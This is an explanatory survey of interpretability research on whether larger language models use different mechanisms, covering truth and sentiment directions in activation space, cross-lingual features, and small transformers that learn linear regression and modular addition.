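Models of different sizes can have different numbers of layers, so the table converts the layer numbers above to a share of each network's depth. Only rows with the same measurement are directly comparable.

| Model | Measurement | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | MLPs with the clearest role at the subject | 3–8 of 28 | 11–29% |
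| GPT-NeoX (20B) | MLPs with the clearest role at the subject | 6–10 of 44 | 14–23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Subject needs no more processing | 4.6 of 32 | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B | Subject needs no more processing | 8.0 of 36 | 22% |
| GPT-2 small (0.1B) | Shift from country to capital | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| GPT-2 Large (0.8B) | Shift from country to capital | 27 of 36 | 75% |

GPT-NeoX is more than three times the size of GPT-J, but the middle of the range is at nearly the same relative depth in both, about 20%. The two GPT-2 models differ by 8 percentage points, which is the width of a single layer in GPT-2 small. The two 8-billion-parameter models differ by about as much, although they are the same size. GPT-2 XL is much smaller than GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but its MLP effect peaks deeper, around layer 17, or 35% of its depth. The location of that peak is imprecise, however, because ten layers were restored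 at a time.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from causal tracing, which identifies two groups of layers. One retrieves facts at the subject's tokens, and the other extracts the answer at tokens near the end of the prompt. Each group's share of the network seems roughly constant across Pythia-12B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, so deeper models would have more layers in each group but no new groups. Many layers within a group may do similar work, and their errors may average out.

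This account of how recall changes with size is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers ran causal tracing on six Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using one sentence about the Space Needle. Only the largest gave a usable result, because the others assigned almost no probability to "Seattle" even without noise. The comparison therefore relies on one sentence in one Pythia model and on published results for three models outside the Pythia family.

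The evidence so far suggests that as models get larger and deeper, recall mostly moves to higher-numbered layers. The differences between attention and MLPs depend more on model family than on size, and some of them also depend on the test. None of these studies clearly shows a larger model recalling facts in a different way from a smaller model in the same family. However, most of them looked for the strongest site and did not measure the others against it, so they could easily have missed a change in how much each route contributes.

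## Truth and sentiment as directions in activation space

Two models can recall a fact in similar layers but encode it in different forms. Truth is the best-studied example. When a model reads "The city of Chicago is in Canada", its activations may carry a signal that the statement is false. Researchers have asked whether this signal is more general in larger models, so that the same direction distinguishes true from false statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers.

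In the LLaMA-2 family, the truth direction seems to become more general between 7 and 70 billion parameters. But later work found a similar progression across the layers of a single model, so part of the difference between sizes could depend on which layers the researchers compared. Researchers found a linear direction for sentiment at every size they tested, and no study discussed here shows sentiment becoming more linear in larger models.

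### What a linear representation is

A model represents a property linearly if it has a linear direction $\theta$ for it, so that the score $\theta \cdot x$ of an activation $x$ shows whether the property is present. The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers instead of several thousand. The first tracks whether a statement is true, and the second tracks whether it names a city and a country that often occur together in text.

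| Statement | True? | Activation | Score with $\theta = (2, 6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 4) | 26 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | yes | (1, 2) | 14 |
| Chicago is in Canada | no | (−1, −2) | −14 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | no | (−1, −4) | −26 |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | (1, −3) | −16 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 3) | 16 |

The direction comes from the first four statements. The true ones average (1, 3) and the false ones average (−1, −3), so the direction is their difference, (2, 6). It separates these four but gets both negated statements wrong, because it depends mostly on whether the city and country match.

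A researcher who tested this direction only on more statements of the form "Paris is in France" would see perfect accuracy. Any property that correlates with truth in that dataset can produce this result. If a direction also works on other topics and sentence forms, that is better evidence that it tracks truth, because a shortcut for cities is unlikely to help with the meanings of Spanish words. It still isn't proof, since a property such as "widely believed" could correlate with truth on every topic.

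Including negated statements in the training data removes the shortcut. With equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, the averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference, (2, 0), depends only on truth. So a direction can fail to transfer even when the model has a general one, as in this example, where the other property varied more.

### Truth in three sizes of LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple statements on three topics, each in two opposite forms:

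| Topic | One form | Opposite form |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of … is in … | The city of … is not in … |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word … means … | The Spanish word … does not mean … |
| Numbers from 51 to 99 | … is larger than … | … is smaller than … |

They also joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or", and took three more varied collections of claims from earlier studies. To check whether a supposed truth direction only tracked how probable the text was, they used another dataset of ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Probable text can be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country.

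To find where the models store truth, the researchers patched activations between prompts that differed in one city, which made the final statement true in one and false in the other. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the verdict changed when they patched any of three places: the city's name, the end of the statement or the end of the prompt. The researchers studied the end of the statement, mostly the full stop, because an activation there can reflect the whole sentence.

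They then plotted these activations along the two directions in which they varied most. The number comparisons gave a different picture at each size:

| Model | Arrangement of "larger than" and "smaller than" statements |
|---|---|
| 7B | Clusters reflect surface features, such as the word "eighty" |
| 13B | True and false separate in both sets, but in opposite directions |
| 70B | True and false separate in the same direction in both sets |

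In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction learned from "larger than" statements would therefore label true "smaller than" statements as false. The model's main direction for city statements also separated true from false statements in several other datasets, including some of the more varied ones, but it was roughly at right angles to the direction for negated city statements.

The researchers also trained probes on some datasets and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy was higher in the larger models. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on the two kinds of number comparison labelled more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly with each of three training methods. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely, so the models must encode something besides how likely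 a text is.

### Does changing the direction change the answer?

For a causal test, Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the activations at the end of a false statement about a Spanish word. They checked whether the model then judged the statement true. With $D$ for the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

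A value of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. The researchers also subtracted the direction from true statements to make them look false. They reported results for the two larger models. These are the effects of difference-of-means directions:

| Direction learned from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
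|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Directions learned from cities or numbers changed whether both models judged statements about Spanish words to be true, so the 13-billion-parameter model already uses something that these topics share. The only large gain with size was for the direction learned from the two number datasets combined. This fits the plots, because if the two datasets point in opposite directions in the smaller model, their averages partly cancel and leave only a short vector to add.

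The last row weakens the evidence, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text made false statements look true about as well as the directions learned from factual statements. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so this test can hardly distinguish them. Negated Spanish statements would have been a harder test, because their correlation is −0.89.

### What might change with size

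Marks and Tegmark suggested that small models linearly represent surface features of a text, and larger models more abstract properties such as truth. Models of intermediate size might represent something like "close association", which links Beijing with China in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China".

Their explanation of the middle stage allows a model to have both kinds of direction at once. What the plots show then depends on which one varies more. In the numerical example, suppose the truth signal grew and the association signal shrank, so that a typical true statement was (3, 1) and a typical true negated statement was (3, −1). The difference of means would be (6, 2), and the negated statement would score 16, which correctly marks it as true. The change with size would then be a shift in the relative strength of two existing directions, not a change of representation.

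The results at 13 billion parameters favour this reading, because training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. The 7-billion-parameter results are harder to interpret. The model may not have computed which number was larger, leaving no truth signal to encode, or it may encode truth along a direction with too little variation to show up in the plots. Showing that a small model encodes truth nonlinearly would require a nonlinear probe that succeeds where a linear one fails.

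The comparison also covers only three models, with one training run each. Only the largest uses grouped-query attention, so size is not the only difference between them.

### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional region of activation space. One direction, $t_G$, separates true from false in any statement. The other, $t_P$, reverses when the statement is negated. An activation is then roughly

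$$\mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. In the numerical example, $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ averages (0, 3).

This formula accounts for all the arrangements that Marks and Tegmark saw with negation. Ordinary true and false statements separate along $t_G + t_P$, and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. These two directions are nearly opposite if $t_P$ is much longer than $t_G$, at right angles if $t_P$ and $t_G$ have the same length, and nearly the same if $t_G$ is much longer. A gradual change in the relative lengths can therefore look like a series of distinct representations.

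Bürger and colleagues found both directions in versions of Llama 3 8B, LLaMA-2 13B and Gemma 7B, so a general truth direction does not require 70 billion parameters. But these models come from different families, so we cannot tell from them whether $t_G$ gets stronger with size.

### The same progression inside one model

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured the two directions layer by layer in the 32-layer, instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. In layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ about 10%. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about a third. By the middle layers, $t_G$ dominated. Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-dimensional region is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal form of truth.

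They measured transfer by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on ordinary city statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both ordinary and negated statements.

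Marks and Tegmark had found a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-13B, where the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. The differences that seem to separate a small model from a large one therefore also appear between layers of a single model. If a researcher compares only one layer of each model, the smaller model may just be at an earlier stage of the same progression.

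Marks and Tegmark reported that their main results did not depend much on which middle layer they used, so this probably does not explain everything. A better comparison would follow $t_G$ and $t_P$ through every layer at each size. If small models also reach the aligned stage, but in later layers, size changes where the general direction appears. If they never reach it, even for statements they can judge correctly, the claim about scale would be much stronger.

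### How general is the truth direction?

In models of any size, a truth direction can depend on the type of statement and the wording of the prompt. Poulis and colleagues included statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. For these statements and for arithmetic, truth became readable only in later layers, and the directions were less stable from layer to layer. Telling the model to judge whether each statement was correct also changed the directions. A difference between two models could therefore come from the statements or the prompt.

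*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on seven datasets pointed in nearly perpendicular directions and transferred poorly. Training on a mixture of tasks did not fix this, and combining directions from other tasks could not recover the best direction for a new one. These probes predict whether the model's own answer is right, so the result does not directly contradict Marks and Tegmark. A model can represent "Chicago is in Canada" as false without representing its own mistakes in the same way.

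More than one direction may also affect the model's verdict on a statement. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found that a difference-of-means direction had a strong effect, as did other directions perpendicular to it. Even if a small and a large model each have a direction that changes their verdicts, the two directions may not play the same role.

The remaining claim about scale is fairly narrow. For simple factual statements, the truth directions for different topics and sentence forms are more closely aligned in larger LLaMA-2 models at the layers that Marks and Tegmark examined.

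### Why a truth direction might form

A language model learns to predict text without being told which statements are true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a truth direction helps with prediction because true statements tend to occur together, and so do false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. The researchers found that, in a collection of news articles, two events mentioned in the same article were both labelled definitely false about twice as often as expected by chance.

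They tested the idea in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell whether the first attribute was correct will predict the second one better. If there are many possible attributes, the average saving in bits is

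$$-\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is a full bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The model detects false statements in three steps:

1. It memorises the correct attribute of each subject.
2. When it reads a subject and an attribute, the head adds up a contribution from each. If they match, the contributions largely cancel. If they don't, something is left over.
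3. The model then rescales the whole vector to a standard length. The leftover part makes the vector for a false statement longer, so rescaling shrinks everything else in it more.

For example, suppose the rest of the vector has length 3 and a false statement leaves a perpendicular remainder of length 4. The total length is then 5, and rescaling it to 1 reduces the rest to 0.6. If a true statement leaves no remainder, the rest has length 1 after rescaling. A linear probe can detect this difference. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model without the rescaling step, no linear direction separates true from false at the first attribute. Rescaling also makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true statement than after a false one.

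When all parts of such a model were trained on 512 subjects with $\rho = 0.99$, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches. Small transformers with 2, 5 and 9 layers, trained on natural sentences about facts, also memorised first and later separated true statements from false ones.

The pattern is less clear in a real language model. The researchers gave saved versions of Pythia-6.9B a series of statements that were all true or all false, followed by a factual prompt. They measured how often the model completed the fact correctly and how accurately a probe classified the preceding statements as true or false.

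| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Memorisation starts to rise first, but the two then improve together. The researchers also found no sign that rescaling creates the truth direction in Pythia-6.9B, where the signal builds gradually over many layers. So the simple model may explain why a truth direction is useful, but not how a large model computes it.

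There is some evidence that the truth direction affects predictions in Llama 3 8B, another large model. Putting false sentences before a factual prompt made the right answer about 4.6 times less likely than putting true sentences there did. Adding the truth direction tended to raise the right answer's probability again.

### Does this account predict an effect of size?

This account predicts a minimum model size more clearly than a steady trend with size. The benefit of tracking truth depends on the text, not the model, and even a single layer can track it. When Ravfogel and colleagues varied the width of their one-layer model and the number of facts, the truth direction persisted in every case except at the smallest width, 32. The proportion of true examples affected how long the direction took to appear, which suggests that the training data and the length of training matter too.

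The account also implies that the truth direction should cover more statements in larger models, because they usually memorise more facts. A model can detect that a statement contradicts a fact only if it has memorised that fact. The wider coverage would not make the direction any more linear or abstract.

The experiments do not explain the trend in LLaMA-2. The models trained on natural sentences were given only one kind of fact at a time, so they cannot show why cities and Spanish words would share a direction. The account may not apply to number comparisons, because a model could compute them instead of memorising them. A useful next step would be to repeat the Pythia-6.9B measurements at every Pythia size, using only facts that each model has memorised.

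### Sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction with positive words at one end and negative words at the other. They used three models, mostly for different tasks:

| Model | Main task |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Complete a short film review written from a template |
| Pythia-1.4B | Classify film reviews as positive or negative |
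| Pythia-2.8B | Predict how a person who loves or hates parties will feel about an invitation |

In GPT-2 small, five methods of finding the sentiment direction gave similar results, with cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Activation along this direction also depended on context. In a phrase such as "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" started negative and became positive in later layers.

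To test causality in Pythia-1.4B, the researchers took pairs of real film reviews with opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the activations that lay along the sentiment direction. With a direction optimised to change answers on template reviews, this reversed the model's answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. A direction computed as a simple difference of means reversed 17% of answers, so the models probably also represent sentiment in other ways.

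### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Tigges and colleagues found that the models collect sentiment at words and punctuation marks that have none of their own. In the stories about parties, Pythia-2.8B reads a phrase such as "John hates parties," and uses it several sentences later. They replaced the values that attention heads could read from this phrase with those from a story in which John loves parties. Replacing the values for the whole phrase reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Replacing only those for the commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as replacing only those for the words.

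The punctuation mattered more when the answer was further away. With no extra text after the phrases, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the words before them. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text added, the ratio was 1.15.

The same thing happened with real film reviews. The researchers chose reviews that contained commas and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%.

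Pythia-2.8B seemed to rely on summaries of sentiment at punctuation more than GPT-2 small did, but its task was also harder, and no smaller Pythia model could do it. In LLaMA-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, the full stop carried information about whether a statement was true, both for statements about cities and for those about Spanish words. At 70 billion, it did so only for cities. Together, these results show no clear trend towards larger models collecting more or less information at punctuation.

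### Does sentiment become more linear with size?

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on several layers of LLaMA models of different sizes. The probes detected sentiment at every size. In classifying text as positive or negative, they worked best on the middle layers and were up to 14% more accurate than prompting the model. The last token did not always give the best results, which fits the finding that sentiment information accumulates at earlier positions.

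In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's response to sentiment lies along one direction, which a probe's accuracy does not measure. They studied versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, such as a changed restaurant reservation, each positively and negatively in four tones and for four audiences. Subtracting the negative version's activation from the positive version's shows what changes with sentiment when the event, tone and audience stay the same.

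The average of these differences pointed in almost the same direction for every tone and audience, with median cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. But for an individual pair of texts, the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. Removing the directions related to tone and audience from the remainder made both much harder to recover, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

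In Llama, adding the direction for a tone changed the style of the output while keeping the requested positive or negative outcome in 98.7% of cases. Much of the remainder could reflect details of the wording or the event, so the study does not show that tone and audience account for all of it.

These studies show that sentiment is at least partly linear at every size tested, from GPT-2 small upwards, but not that it becomes more linear with size. Tigges and colleagues tested different models on different tasks, and Du and colleagues used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Di Palma and colleagues compared sizes, but successful probes at each size are not evidence that the representation changes form. The share of each difference that lies along the common direction would be a better measure to compare across a model family.

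If even GPT-2 small has a sentiment direction, small models can probably tell good reviews from bad ones, so their failure to follow swapped sentiment labels probably has another cause.

### Features shared between languages

Comparisons between languages also provide evidence that larger models represent meaning more abstractly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by approximating its MLPs with a second network made of *features*, units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. It compared translations of the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, measuring overlap as the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph divided by the number active in either. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between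 languages with different scripts. According to Anthropic, Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that the smaller model does. This is consistent with larger models representing concepts in a way that depends less on the language of the text, but two models are too few to establish a trend with size. The overlap could also depend on the training data or on how well the second network approximates each model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing in the later layers. Varying both the mixture and the model's size could separate the effect of size from that of the training data.

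## Small transformers whose algorithm is known

For some mathematical tasks, researchers can list the candidate algorithms, train small transformers on a single task, and check which algorithm each transformer matches. They can't do this for a task like judging a film review, because nobody can list all the methods a language model might use.

Two well-studied tasks are fitting a line to examples and adding numbers on a clock face. In both, the algorithm that best matches the network changes with the network's size. In line fitting, the predictions change too, so the networks do not behave alike. In clock addition, every network gives the right answers, but researchers disagree about whether there are really two algorithms.

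### Fitting a line to the examples in a prompt

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on prompts of up to 40 input-label pairs. Each label is a weighted sum of the input's numbers, and the weights change from prompt to prompt, as in Shi and colleagues' theory of swapped labels.

Statisticians have several methods for inferring the weights. Suppose the prompt gives the points (1, 2) and (2, 3) and asks for the label at 3, and the line has to pass through the origin, so that $y = wx$. *Least squares* chooses the weight $w$ with the smallest total squared error. *Ridge regression* also penalises large weights, which pulls $w$ towards zero. *Gradient descent* starts from a guess, here zero, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For these points, $\sum x^2 = 5$ and $\sum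 xy = 8$. If gradient descent minimises half the total squared error, the results are:

| Method | Weight | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of size 0.1 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Ridge regression with penalty 1 | 8 / (5 + 1) ≈ 1.33 | 4.0 |
| Least squares | 8 / 5 = 1.6 | 4.8 |

Akyürek and colleagues gave the same prompts to the transformers and to these methods, and averaged the squared difference between their predictions. To compare transformers of different depths, they used prompts with fewer examples than unknown weights. Many sets of weights then fit the examples perfectly, so different methods can give very different answers.

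Transformers with one layer came closest to a single gradient step, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Making the networks wider produced a similar shift.

The one-layer models were closer to a gradient step than to the alternatives, but the match was still poor. The researchers also chose the best width and number of heads separately for each depth, so depth was not the only thing that varied.

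The algorithm a transformer matches depends on its training data as well as its size. When the labels were noisy, a large transformer matched ridge regression instead of least squares, and the best-matching penalty rose with the noise level. This is the statistically optimal response to noise. It also means that a large model trained on noisy data can resemble a smaller one trained on clean data.

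The researchers could tell the models apart only because their predictions differed (2.4 versus 4.8), so this is also not a case of equal behaviour with different mechanisms.

### What the layers compute

A transformer whose predictions match a method's may not follow that method's steps. In the example, gradient descent predicts 3.6 after two steps and 4.2 after three, on either side of ridge regression's 4.0. A transformer that runs a few steps of gradient descent could therefore appear to use ridge regression. The changes with depth might then come from deeper networks running more steps of the same procedure.

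The evidence for gradient descent is strongest in very simple transformers. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) trained a single layer of linear attention, the simplified kind that Shi and colleagues analysed, and found that it performed identically to one step of gradient descent. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that the best possible layer of this kind takes one such step, adjusted for how the inputs vary.

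Deeper, more realistic transformers seem to improve their estimates faster than gradient descent does. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a new output step for every layer, so that they could read off a prediction partway through the network. They compared these predictions with gradient descent and with *iterative Newton's method*, which repeatedly improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S$, the matrix version of $\sum x^2$:

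$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

In the example, $S$ is 5, so $M$ should approach 1/5, and the prediction is $3 \times 8 \times M$. If $M$ starts at 0.1, the two methods begin with the same prediction but soon separate:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Second | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Third | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 4.5 | 4.78 |

Gradient descent takes eight steps to reach 4.78. Fu and colleagues found that each middle layer of their transformer made about as much progress as three Newton updates, and some layers matched hundreds of gradient descent steps. The transformer also performed well on inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. Such inputs greatly slow gradient descent.

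This is better evidence than a match at the final layer, but it still compares predictions rather than internal steps. Fu and colleagues note that another group later found a variant of gradient descent that improves as fast as Newton's method, so speed alone cannot identify the algorithm.

Using probes, Akyürek and colleagues found that $\sum xy$ became readable around layer 7 of their models and the least-squares weights around layer 12. This is the order one would expect if the models used the first to compute the second. Nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones. But *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), which studies transformers trained to extract a digit of a number written in another base, argues that only causal tests can show whether a model uses such quantities to produce its answer.

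A small transformer can also learn to calculate the answer directly. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, designed a network that applies the textbook least-squares formula using two layers, two heads and vectors of four numbers. The formula requires a division, which attention cannot easily do, so the network uses the step that rescales each vector to a standard size. If the divisor is by far the largest number in the vector, rescaling divides everything else by it. Hagiwara then trained a network to output least-squares predictions, with a penalty that favours small weights, and found that it mainly used this method rather than gradient steps.

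Larger transformers do not seem to run any standard algorithm exactly. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with 20 equations and five unknowns. The 64-layer model had an average squared error of about $10^{-8}$, hardly better than the 32-layer model. Gradient descent eventually became almost a million times more accurate than either.

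Liu and colleagues also gave a 12-layer transformer problems whose labels were ten times larger than in training. Its squared error rose by a factor of $10^8$, while gradient descent remained about as precise as before. The transformer's procedure therefore resembles a standard algorithm only on inputs like those it was trained on. They attribute part of the problem to attention, because they proved that a single attention head cannot multiply two numbers exactly.

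The best-supported conclusion about regression is that deeper transformers get closer to the least-squares answer. It is much less certain whether they also switch algorithms.

### Adding on a circle: Clock and Pizza

Modular addition is a better test of whether networks that behave the same can use different mechanisms, because networks can learn it perfectly. It works like adding hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 when the modulus is 12.

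Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on modular addition with a modulus of 59. In many of them, the vector for each number contained its position on one or more circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the coordinates

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

At the lowest frequency, $k = 1$, the numbers 0 to 58 go round the circle once in order. At $k = 2$, they go round twice.

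The researchers described two ways to add numbers $a$ and $b$ with such a circle. The *Clock* algorithm, which an earlier study had found, adds their angles. This requires multiplication:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

Attention can supply the products, because its weights depend on the input and it multiplies other vectors by these weights. The network then scores each candidate answer $c$ by

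$$\text{Clock}(c) = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

This is highest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer.

The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two positions instead. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The part in brackets points in a direction that is half the angle of the sum. The MLP doubles this angle using absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$. The score is then

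$$\text{Pizza}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The additional factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For example, 15 + 15 and 30 + 0 both equal 30, so Clock gives the candidate answers the same scores for both pairs. At the lowest frequency, Pizza's factor is 1 for 15 + 15 but only about 0.03 for 30 + 0. The numbers 30 and 0 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre and its direction hardly affects the scores. The right answer still scores highest, but by a margin almost 40 times smaller than for 15 + 15.

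A second frequency solves this problem. At $k = 2$, the numbers 30 and 0 are almost at the same point, and the factor is about 1. Zhong and colleagues found that a network that seemed to use Pizza needed several frequencies. When they kept only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. A network that seemed to use Clock got every sum right with three circles.

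### Which algorithm a network learns

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One, *gradient symmetricity*, is how similarly a candidate's score responds to small changes in the two input vectors. Pizza adds the vectors before doing anything else, so the responses should be identical. Gradient symmetricity was 0.99 for their typical Pizza network and 0.33 for their typical Clock network.

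*Distance irrelevance* is based on the score of the right answer. It is the average spread of this score among sums with the same difference $a - b$, divided by its spread across all sums:

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of } \mathrm{std}(\text{score} \mid a-b=d)}{\mathrm{std}(\text{score})}$$

A low value means that the score depends mainly on the difference, as Pizza predicts. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

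To find out what determines the algorithm, the researchers varied the *attention rate* $\alpha$, which mixes a network's learned attention weights $A$ with constant ones:

$$A' = \alpha A + (1-\alpha)J$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. At $\alpha = 0$, attention can only add vectors together. At $\alpha = 1$, the network is an ordinary transformer. They trained many one-layer networks with random attention rates and widths from 32 to 512. Among the networks that used circles and got every validation example right, those with low attention rates mostly matched Pizza and those with high rates mostly matched Clock.

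Clock took over at a higher attention rate in wider networks. So at some attention rates, narrow networks tended towards Clock and wide ones towards Pizza, with equal accuracy. This result shows more directly than most language model studies that size can affect the mechanism, and it comes from many training runs. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention, whose weights remain single numbers. However, an ordinary transformer is at the Clock end of the range, so making it wider won't necessarily change its algorithm.

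Depth had a larger effect, but it is harder to interpret. About 34% of the one-layer networks met the researchers' standard for circular representations, but only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest had arrangements such as lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not fully analyse. Their standard was strict, so some of these networks may still have used circles for part of the computation.

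### Pizza steps with Clock-like outputs

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the MLP in a Pizza network doubles the angle. Each neuron responds to the midpoint from a slightly different direction $\phi$. Adding up their contributions approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

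ReLU, the MLP's nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In a network with 512 neurons, the estimates were within 3 to 5% of the true values. More neurons would allow a finer approximation, which may be another reason wide networks tend to use Pizza.

The network's final scores looked more like Clock's, however. The Clock formula explained 98% of their variation, and the Pizza formula 86%. Most neurons also responded weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one, which added a term proportional to

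$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

For 30 + 0 at the lowest frequency, the first factor is about 1, so this term raises the right answer's score where Pizza is weakest. For 15 + 15, the factor is −1, so the term slightly lowers a score that is already high. The scores therefore depend less on the difference between the two numbers.

A network can therefore average its inputs, as Pizza does, and still produce scores that resemble Clock's.

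### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm, which they call the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*.

The original theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both lists.

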